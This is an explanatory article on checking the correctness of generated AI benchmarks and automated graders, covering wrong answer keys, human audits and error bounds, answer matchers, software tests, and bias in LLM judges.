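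A successful replay is good evidence that the recorded path leads to the recorded answer, but weaker evidence that the question as worded has no other answer. In one published example, the solver must work out the cost of potatoes and butter for a family reunion, and the question includes the line "my aunt's family decided not to come". This leaves it unclear whether the aunt herself is coming, and repeating the calculation cannot settle that. The answer happens to be $10.48 either way, because the family needs 12.25 potatoes without her and 13.75 with her, and in both cases has to buy two bags of potatoes and two sticks of butter.

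Tasks that depend on live web pages can also go out of date. Another example task takes the Moon's closest distance to Earth and two marathon records from Wikipedia, so an edit there could change the answer after validation.

TRACE's difficulty filter works against its other checks. Another agent attempts each task without seeing the recorded solution, and if it reliably succeeds, the system removes or reworks the task as too easy. In the first round, this reduced 165 tasks to 123. An agent will almost never "solve" a task whose recorded answer is wrong, so faulty tasks stay in. If 8 of the 165 tasks (about 5%) had wrong answers, they would make up 6.5% of the remaining 123. Guo and colleagues did not have people review all the tasks, so it is unclear how many faulty ones remain. *BenchEvolver*, by contrast, treats agreement with an independent solver as a reason to keep an item.

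### Subjects that these methods do not cover

Running code helps only when the answer follows from a calculation, a program's behavior or repeatable steps. Cheng and colleagues expect VeRA to extend from competition mathematics to code reasoning, constraint puzzles, quantitative science and some kinds of planning. They exclude conceptual multiple-choice questions, commonsense questions and proofs. When they tried VeRA on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, they had to use language models to validate the answers to the 871 new versions, and they report those results separately.

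Running code also can't check answers to most questions about history and law, or to tasks like translation and essay writing, where many different responses can be good. Replay can check some factual answers, but only as far as the sources are reliable. For example, it can confirm that a web page gives a certain date for a battle, but not that the date is right.

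## Checking answers that no program can compute

To check answers to most questions about history, law or medicine, a benchmark builder has to rely on documents, the judgment of models, or people. Some of these methods also work for textbook problems that involve calculation, where a model can check the reasoning without running code.

### Tying the answer to a source

In YourBench, the generator has to support each answer with quotations from one section of a document. To check them, a program looks for the stretch of text most similar to each quotation and computes

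match = 2 × (characters in common) ÷ (length of quotation + length of stretch)

An exact copy scores 1. The item stays if its quotations average above 0.85. Shashidhar and colleagues chose this threshold to remove unsupported items without losing too many valid ones.

This check shows that the quotation exists, but not that the answer follows from it. Suppose a page contains "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1957." If the question asks when the bridge opened and the generator stores 1957, it can quote the whole sentence and score 1. Small copying errors also pass the check. A generator that quotes "The bridge opened in 1937" still scores at least 0.96.

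A question can be ambiguous even when its stored answer is correct and supported by an exact quotation. Suppose that, according to one section of a town's annual report, the council approved the budget on March 4, and according to a later section, it approved a revised budget on June 10. The generator uses the first section to write the question "When did the council approve the budget?" and stores "March 4" as the reference answer. The program finds the supporting sentence and keeps the item. A model that answers "June 10" is marked wrong, although the same report supports its answer. To catch this, the check would also have to search for support for other answers.

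The human ratings of YourBench address ambiguity more directly, because annotators counted a question as valid only if it was clear. But their criteria did not include whether the stored answer was right, so the validity rate of about 85% does not measure how many stored answers are correct.

Validity also depended on the generator, at 96% for questions by OpenAI's o3 mini and 81% for those by Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba. However, o3 mini's questions were the least varied, perhaps because it kept to routine facts. A builder who picks the generator with the fewest faulty questions may therefore get a narrower test.

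### Checking the steps of a solution

When an answer takes several steps of reasoning, there may be no single passage to quote. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, have a model write the solution before the question. The designer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads a textbook chapter and builds a series of steps, each of which applies something from the chapter to earlier results. It then writes a multiple-choice question that requires those steps. For a simple finance question, they might be:

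1. $1,000 at 5% a year grows to $1,102.50 in two years.
2. The interest is $102.50.
3. A 10% tax on the interest takes $10.25.
4. $1,092.25 remains.

A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, receives the chapter, the steps and the question, and verifies that each step is valid, that the stored answer follows and that every other option is wrong. Islam and colleagues argue that this is easier and more reliable than solving the problem from scratch. But no program runs the steps, so the check depends on the verifier's judgment.

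A question can also be missing information even when every step in its answer is valid. If the question above does not say that the interest compounds, a reader could calculate $100 of interest, subtract $10 in tax and arrive at $1,090. The designer therefore uses a separate pass to check each question for missing definitions and assumptions.

The method produced three benchmarks, in machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. Of the 2,014 candidates with a recorded outcome, 1,890 passed the final verification on the first attempt, 116 passed after repairs, and the system discarded 8. It then removed near-duplicates, which left 1,854 questions. Candidates that asked the solver to design or compose something passed about 80% of their verification attempts, compared with more than 95% for the other types.

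The high pass rate is weak evidence of how many keys are correct. The verifier had repaired faulty steps and answers before the final check, which also covers matters such as formatting. A lenient verifier would produce a high pass rate too.

Two experts provided better evidence by solving a random sample of 202 questions themselves. They found three wrong reference answers, all in machine learning. In each case, the solution left out or misapplied a constant or scaling factor when using a theorem or bound. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the rest of the step looks correct.

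The experts also examined 88 questions on which Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had been marked wrong, since a strong model's answer will often differ from a wrong key. They found two more errors, a rate barely higher than in the random sample. Wrong keys may be rare, but the sample could also have missed some, because the same two models had written and verified the questions. Any question whose wrong key both models repeated would have been left out. Questions that GPT-5.4 failed would have made a more independent sample.

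The scores are weak evidence of such repeated mistakes. Gemini scored between 98% and 100% on each of the four types of machine-learning question. If 3% of those keys are wrong, as in the random sample, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%. The sample is too small to tell whether mistakes were repeated.

Islam and colleagues chose models from different companies to make shared mistakes less likely. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) suggests this precaution may not help much. One model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Adding a Gemma model as an auditor did not reduce the share of incorrect results. The combined system's gain over a single judge ranged from 3 to 10 points and was largest where its errors least resembled the judge's, although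 the comparison covered only six set-ups. A builder can measure how similar the errors are on items with known answers before choosing a verifier.

### Agreement among a panel

A panel of models can help find wrong keys after the items are finished. If every model gives the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is suspect.

A recent test of this idea used MMLU, a popular set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) presents MMLU-Redux, an expert review of part of the set. The reviewers found errors such as an answer recorded as C when the correct one was B, and questions with missing context.

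In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answer keys of 5,406 MMLU questions with the answers of 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models agreed on an answer other than the key in 69 cases. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. In the other two, experts chose a different option or found no option fully correct.

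One question was what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The reference answer was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

When every model on the panel disagreed with the key, the key was wrong at least 91% of the time. But the models unanimously opposed only 34 of the 85 keys in the comparison that MMLU-Redux's experts had already corrected. A key isn't flagged if even one model agrees with it, and some models may have memorized wrong keys from copies of MMLU in their training data.

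The overlap between the two searches also allows a rough estimate of the total. The panel caught 34 of the 85 errors known from MMLU-Redux, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all errors, its 63 confirmed cases imply

63 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 158 wrong keys

or about 2.9% of the questions. The two searches together found 114, which would leave more than 40 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because an obvious error is more likely to turn up in both searches.

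Unanimity among models is much less informative when they share a misconception. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four models' answers to yes-or-no questions about writing systems with reference data. On 172 items, all four gave the same wrong answer. Of these items, 75 were about whether people use a script for religion, and the models all answered yes when the reference answer was no. A benchmark builder who treated unanimous disagreement with the reference answer as proof that it was wrong would have replaced 172 right answers with wrong ones. Four models can agree on a wrong answer more easily when there are only two options, but the concentration of errors on one topic suggests a shared belief.

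The panel's answers and the key can combine in four ways:

| | Panel gives the right answer | Panel shares a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Key is right | No flag | False alarm |
| Key is wrong | Flag | No flag if the key contains the same misconception |

The bottom right-hand case is a particular danger for generated benchmarks. People wrote the MMLU keys, so the models were unlikely to repeat the errors in them unless they had seen those errors in training. Models often share mistakes, so when a model writes the key, the panel may well make the same mistake and the wrong key will look well supported. The MMLU results therefore probably overstate how well the method works on generated items.

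### Suspicious patterns of passes and failures

A panel can reveal a faulty item even when its members disagree. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* presents a method from a 2025 paper for finding ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors. The method needs only a table of which models passed which items.

Suppose six models answer a yes-or-no question. Their overall scores on the benchmark appear in the top row:

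| Overall score | 90% | 85% | 80% | 60% | 55% | 50% | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | +0.54 |
| Reversed key | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | −0.54 |

A negative correlation between success on an item and overall score is a reason to recheck the item. When the answer key is correct, better models tend to pass, so the correlation is usually positive. If the generator stores "no" where it should have stored "yes", every pass becomes a fail and the correlation changes sign.

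The Stanford AI Lab describes two further signals that compare items with each other. Both are based on the idea that models that pass one item should be more likely to pass another. If a benchmark's average score captures everything it measures about a model, then under some further assumptions no two items should be negatively correlated, so an item that breaks this pattern is suspect.

Experts reviewed the 50 items flagged as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of faulty items, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. The share was lower in the other eight. Reviewing flagged items takes much less effort than reading thousands in random order, but too many of the flagged items are sound for a builder to delete them all automatically.

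A sound item can be flagged if it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark does not. In a small panel, chance alone will produce some negative correlations. A flag also does not identify the fault. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai exam questions, a native speaker found that scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the one for three. Other questions were presented as tests of logic but depended on cultural norms and had no single correct answer.

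The signals also miss many faults. The researchers tested them on GSM8K, where people had already identified 88 faulty questions. Each signal's first flags included many of these questions but its later flags included few, and different signals caught different faults.

When a wrong key makes every model fail an item, correlations can't reveal the fault because strong and weak models score the same on it. Flagging items where the models unanimously disagree with the key can catch some of these cases, so the two methods complement each other. Neither is likely to find a wrong key when the strongest models give the same wrong answer.

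To save experts more time, the Stanford team also had a language model review the items first. Given the question, the key and several responses, the model classifies the item as valid or invalid and gives a reason. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, 98% of the items that OpenAI's o1 flagged as faulty were faulty. But about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty items had grading errors and only about one had a wrong key, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well a model finds wrong keys.

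### Flaws in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice items can also fail because of their options. The key may be correct while a second option is equally correct, or the options may give the answer away. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, adapted three checks from education research:

- **Copies online.** A program searches the web for the question and its answer, and a language model decides whether the same item appears in the results.
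- **Shortcuts.** Three models try to answer from the options alone and guess what the question was. The item is suspect if most of them pick the right option but the guessed question differs from the real one.
- **Writing errors.** A language model applies 19 rules from a guide for exam writers, such as having only one right answer and making every wrong option plausible.

The guessed question matters because a model can sometimes work out an answer legitimately from the options. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the can because it infers that the question is about recycling has used relevant knowledge, while one that picks it as the only drink has used a shortcut.

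Balepur and colleagues compared the checks with 8,042 human judgments. On items from AI benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the judge, the shortcut check agreed with people 82% of the time and the writing check 81%. A judge that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed 64% and 74% of the time, respectively, so GPT-5 adds information but makes frequent mistakes. On exams written for students, GPT-5 agreed with people 87% of the time, below the 93% it would have reached by never reporting a flaw. The web search missed many copies, but 86% of those it reported were real.

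Some reported flaws are also a matter of taste. One of the 19 rules is to avoid "none of the above", which is the last option in every question that Islam and colleagues generated. Balepur and colleagues accept that this option can help test whether a model will decline to choose a wrong answer.

Still, the reported flaws are linked to differences in scores. When Balepur and colleagues audited 12 benchmarks, models scored higher on items with copies online and lower on items with several writing errors. Removing the items with writing errors changed the ranking of models by more than chance would explain. HellaSwag, whose answer options are model-generated, did worst in the audit, with every item breaking at least two writing rules.

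Attempts to improve a benchmark can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adds answer options that a language model wrote to be wrong. Models' scores fell, as intended, but some of the new options were implausible and others were correct. A model that chooses one of the correct ones is marked wrong, even though the original key is right. Some of the added difficulty is therefore probably spurious, and a builder who adds options has to check them as carefully as the key.

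### What a human audit can show

In the end, all these checks need people to confirm how well they work. Even if an audit finds no errors, some may remain in the items that nobody read. If a share *p* of all items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives

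*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) inspected roughly 25 examples per benchmark. If all 25 are sound, the 95% upper confidence bound on the benchmark's error rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/25</sup>, or about 11%. Such an inspection can reveal a badly broken benchmark, but if 5% of the examples were faulty, it would find none of them more than a quarter of the time (0.95<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.28).

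When an audit does find errors, the same reasoning applies, with the chance of finding that many or fewer in place of the chance of finding none. The random samples that the experts checked for Islam and colleagues give these bounds:

| Benchmark | Items checked | Wrong keys found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 22 | 0 | 12.7% |
| Corporate finance | 80 | 0 | 3.7% |
| Machine learning | 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
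| All three together | 202 | 3 | 3.8% |

Islam and colleagues compare their results with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The combined sample supports the claim that their questions have fewer errors, but the machine-learning sample alone does not, since its true error rate could be as high as MMLU's. The personal finance sample, in which no errors were found, is even weaker evidence because it has only 22 questions.

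The bound assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80% of them, a clean sample of 25 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 14% instead of 11%. The auditors should therefore solve each item before they see the key, as the experts did here, so that a plausible solution does not sway them.

This kind of audit is slow. The experts needed about 24 minutes per question, so it would take 120 hours to check 300 questions, which would bring the bound down to 1% if none had errors. Generating all 1,854 questions cost only $515. If time is short, a builder has to choose between checking random items, which gives an error rate for the whole benchmark, and checking suspicious ones, which usually finds more errors to correct.

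## Testing the automated grader

A correct reference answer is of little use if the grader marks responses incorrectly. A benchmark builder has to measure both the share of wrong responses that the grader passes (false accepts) and the share of right responses that it fails (false rejects). One rate isn't enough, because a grader that passes everything has no false rejects. Both kinds of error shrink the measured gap between models. With a false accept rate of 5% and a false reject rate of 10%, the measured gap is 15% smaller than the true one.

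### Answer matchers

An answer matcher is a program that finds the final answer in a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. It seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one because of how the model wrote it. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples from mathematics, such as a reference answer of "f(x) = 2 x" and a response of "f(x)=2x", or a reference answer of +∞ and a response of ∞.

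Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such errors without human marking by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period or a line break at the end. A matcher that rejects one of these has made a mistake. Four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

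These figures show that a score can depend heavily on a setting that few papers report. They do not measure how many points a model would lose, because real responses contain stray periods and line breaks less often than Xin's test set does.

One of the matchers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers, usually because it could not parse them, but it was right about all the others. A builder should count such crashes separately from rejections, because otherwise a matcher that crashes on every wrong answer looks perfect. The matcher also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. That tolerance is too loose for a question that asks for an exact count, though it may suit a measurement.

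*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three matchers on real responses to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the responses that the matchers passed were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct responses on average and 22% on a harder set of problems. False rejections were more common for stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. A benchmark with such a matcher will therefore understate progress. The problem is worse outside mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites rejection rates of 42–65% for correct answers to general science questions.

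Sending only the rejected answers to a language model for a second check can recover some that the grader wrongly rejected. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of correct responses that passed rose by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the responses that passed were still correct.

### Software tests

Software tests pass wrong programs when they check too little, and they fail right programs when they check for something that the task never asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults:

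- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would crash.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One task described a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

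OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks is lower in the whole benchmark than in the audited sample. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

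The audit began with an automated filter, which read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and search the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish truly incomplete descriptions from those a competent programmer could complete by reading that code. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks (27.4% of those audited) as broken.

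Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from the description, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Where the agent review had assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

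| Fault | Where it lies | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't mention | Tests | False rejects |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Tests | False accepts |
| Description omits requirements that the tests enforce | Description | False rejects |
| Description points toward the wrong behavior | Description | False rejects |

Whether a fault lies in the tests or in the description is partly a matter of viewpoint. OpenAI had earlier blamed the third fault on the tests, which it called too wide. A builder can fix it by adding the requirement to the description or by removing it from the tests.

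The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests are easy to overlook because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

The scores also suggest that many broken tasks can still be passed. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and the model could also have guessed or memorized details that the tests require. A separate audit of the full set, in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, counted only unsolvable tasks and put them at 15–24%.

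OpenAI's reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher than 30%.

### Making weak tests stricter

Several groups have measured how results change when a benchmark's tests check more. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' existing tests, instead of only the test files that the original change had modified, and success rates fell by 4.5 points on average. *UTBoost* (2025) had a language model write additional tests and also fixed the program that reads the test results. On SWE-bench Verified, this exposed 169 solutions that had wrongly passed and changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard.

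Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for wrong solutions that a benchmark's tests accept. Their system first writes tests for the parts of the code that the reference solution affects. It then writes plausible but wrong solutions and, for each one that still passes, adds a test to catch it. It also writes correct alternatives to the reference solution and loosens any test that rejects them.

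In one task, a program has to convert a password to text before handing it to another program. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions passed without doing the conversion. All 25 failed a new test that used a number as the password.

Across the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions that had passed, or about 20%. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected solutions and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in another 35.

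But stricter tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 had new tests that required some peculiarity of the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, the stricter tests would still have rejected 1,683 solutions, about 15%, so the main finding does not depend on the corrections.

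Running the reference solution against each new test is an easy first check that can find many faults. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites, in which 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. But this check cannot find the fault in those 53 tasks, because the reference solution will always pass a test that copies its peculiarities. To find that fault, a builder needs a different correct solution.

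Even sound tests may cover only part of what a user wants. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) gave agents repair tasks with requirements based on real code-review comments. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 broke those requirements. Li built the tasks around such requirements, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary work. Whether the 221 repairs count as false accepts depends on the benchmark's purpose, because they are correct but the reviewers might not have accepted them.

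### Judges with a reference answer or a rubric

A judge can recognize a right answer in unfamiliar wording, which makes it more flexible than a matcher. But it can also pass a wrong answer that sounds right. Gupta and Joshi collected these rates:

| Grader and material | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% |
| Judge with a reference answer, competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
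| Judge with a rubric, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Judge with a rubric, science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The first two rows come from one study and use the same problem set, MATH-500. The matcher would preserve about 90% of a true gap between models, and the judge only about 50%. The second figure covers one judge on one kind of material, and other judges err in the opposite direction. A different scoring model passed only 2.0% of wrong mathematics responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

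Some judges pass responses that contain no answer. In one study in the survey, Llama-3-70B passed 80.6% of these responses on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. All four models are now old. A more recent judge, in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), passed 3 of 100 empty answers, which were its only mistakes in 473 test cases. An ordinary program can mark empty answers wrong before they reach the judge, as the one in that study does.

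A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the risk of bleeding", and the judge decides whether a response meets each one. Builders use rubrics when no single reference answer is enough. The researchers measured the rates in the table by comparing a weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models, so the rates leave out any mistakes that the panel shared. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of judge. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria ranged from 56% to 85% across 18 judges. Guessing would give 50%.

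The rubric can also be wrong or incomplete. If it leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, a judge that applies every criterion perfectly can still pass a dangerous answer. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human markers' verdicts on the same criteria will not reveal this, so some of the markers should also grade the whole response without the rubric.

### Measuring a grader against human marks

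Published error rates for graders rarely carry over to a new benchmark, because they depend on the items, the responses and the grader's settings. A builder should therefore have people mark a sample of real responses from strong and weak models by several developers, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The builder then splits the sample into a tuning set and a test set, adjusts the grader on the tuning set, and measures its error rate once on the test set. Otherwise the grader may fit quirks of the sample and look more accurate than it is.

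Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, followed part of this procedure. Two people marked 40 student projects on a 45-point rubric and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers split the projects into two sets, compared an LLM judge's marks with the human marks on the first set, and changed the judge's prompts and settings where the marks differed. The finished judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave total marks within 10% of the human ones.

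However, they calculated that figure on all 40 projects, including those they had used for tuning, so the judge may be less accurate on new projects. They then used the judge to grade projects by language models, which may have different faults from students' projects. A 10% margin is also wide here, because it is almost 4 points on a mark of 38, and the two best models averaged 38 and 37.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a table called a confusion matrix shows both kinds of error. Suppose the test set has 200 responses:

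| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say right | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| People say wrong | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The false reject rate is 6 ÷ 120 = 5% and the false accept rate is 16 ÷ 80 = 20%. The false accept rate is based on only 80 wrong responses, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 13% to 30%. If most models do well on a benchmark, the builder may have to look for extra wrong responses to mark.

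The grader and the people agree on 178 of the 200 responses, or 89%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. People call 60% of the responses right and the grader passes 65%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with these rates would agree on

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

of responses. Cohen's kappa (*κ*) is the share of the remaining agreement that the grader achieves:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.89 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.77

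A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If 95% of the responses were right, a grader that passed every response would agree with people 95% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on the share of responses that are right. If the grader in the example kept its two error rates but 95% of the responses were right, agreement would rise from 89% to 94% while kappa would fall from 0.77 to 0.55. A builder should therefore report the two error rates as well as kappa.

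The human marks need the same check, because people disagree too. If the human markers barely agree with each other, we can't conclude much about the grader from its low agreement with them. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers each judged 400 pairs of responses, choosing the better one or calling a tie. They agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, a kappa of only 0.48. Agreement is much higher when a task has a definite answer. When Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on mathematics answers with people's, kappa was 0.93.

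### Repeat grading and a second judge

Grading the same responses again shows how much of a score is due to chance. When Hughes and Alexander had their judge mark each student project ten times, the standard deviation averaged 1.2 points out of 45.

Shahidi and colleagues re-ran GPT-5.5 as the judge on two more benchmarks, which their system had built for another organization. Agreement between the runs was 0.81 on Scott's *π*, which resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the combined pass rate of both runs. With only two possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least 50%, so at most about 9.5% of the verdicts changed. They also report that up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. Some of those flips probably came from the agents, which do not write the same code every time.

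A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Hughes and Alexander also had GPT-5.2 grade the 40 student projects. Each judge gave much the same marks every time it graded them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 25.4 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 20.3. These averages cannot both be within 10% of the same human average. The judges agreed more closely about which projects were good, with a correlation of 0.85.

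Shahidi and colleagues' second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, fits the same pattern. It left the ranking unchanged but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. The choice of judge accounted for 11–24% of the variation in scores, the task for 65–73%, and repeated runs for almost none. Averaging many runs of one judge would therefore have removed very little of the difference between judges, and a pass mark chosen for one would not suit the other.

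### Submissions whose right grade is known

Some tests of a grader need no human marking because the builder knows the right grade in advance. Shahidi and colleagues gave their judge five kinds of submission for 142 tasks:

| Submission | Should it pass? | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The change that Meta's engineers made | Yes | 100% |
| A comment that does nothing | No | 0% |
| The change from a different task | No | 0% |
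| Padding of the same size as the real change | No | 0% |
| The first half of the files in the real change | Usually not | 8–28% |

The perfect result in the first row is weak evidence because the judge compares each submission with the engineers' change, and here the submission was that change. A correct solution that works differently would have been a harder test. The next three rows rule out some crude failures, such as rewarding length.

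The half-complete changes are more informative because they resemble what a real agent might submit. A few may work on their own, but the judge probably passed some that did not.

Builders can make similar submissions for other graders. For an answer matcher, they can use Xin's rewritten answers together with slightly altered wrong ones. For software tests, they can use the reference solution, a different correct solution and several plausible wrong ones.

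Artificial submissions cannot cover every mistake that real models make, so experts should also review some verdicts on real attempts. Three engineers did this for Shahidi and colleagues on 30 tasks that two models had each attempted. They rated 40 of the 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong.

In all five wrong verdicts, the judge failed the agent for not supplying details that were in the engineers' change but missing from the task description, such as particular values or the priority of items. Most of the arguable verdicts followed the same pattern. A better judge might be more lenient, but the underlying fault is in the task description, as in many of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

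The review may have overestimated the judge's accuracy. Only one engineer rated each task, and the engineers could see the judge's reasoning and the models' names. They found no wrong passes, but at most 53 of the verdicts were passes, so the 95% upper bound on the share of passes that are wrong is at least 5.5%. The results for half-complete changes are another reason to expect some wrong passes.

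### Whether judges favor their own family

A judge may give higher marks to models from its own family. This is hard to measure, because those models may have written better responses. Awuni and colleagues show how much differences in quality can distort this measurement. They used four families of open models as judges, and each judge compared responses from every pair of families. No judge saw its own responses, because the responses from its family came from a model of another size.

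The gap between how often a judge prefers its own family's responses and how often it prefers other families' depends on the quality of the responses as well as any bias. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's responses 62.0% of the time and the other families' 46.0% of the time on average, but Qwen's responses were the strongest of the four, so the gap may overstate the judge's bias. The Yi judge's figures were 49.7% and 50.1%, which may hide a bias because Yi's responses were the weakest.

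Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same family's responses. The other three judges preferred Qwen's responses 54.4% of the time and Yi's 42.1% of the time. The Qwen and Yi judges each preferred their own family's responses 7.6 points more often than the other judges did. The average difference across all four families was 6.7 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard, where the median gap was about 1 point.

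These models date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed:

- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, it found that judges were modestly more lenient toward their own family.
- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked that same answer.
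- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten judges. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points above others' work, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

Difficult items can also make a judge seem biased toward its own answers when it isn't. A judge that cannot solve an item may accept any wrong answer, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only the difference between how readily a judge favors its own wrong answer and how readily it favors one from a similarly capable model.

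Current judges seem likely to show some favoritism, but the amount varies with the judge and the material, so a builder should measure it for the benchmark in question.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of judges' bias toward models from their own family. The bias more likely arises because judges prefer text they find predictable. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for how predictable each response was to the judge, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This is only a correlation, but such a preference would explain why the bias persists when the names are hidden.

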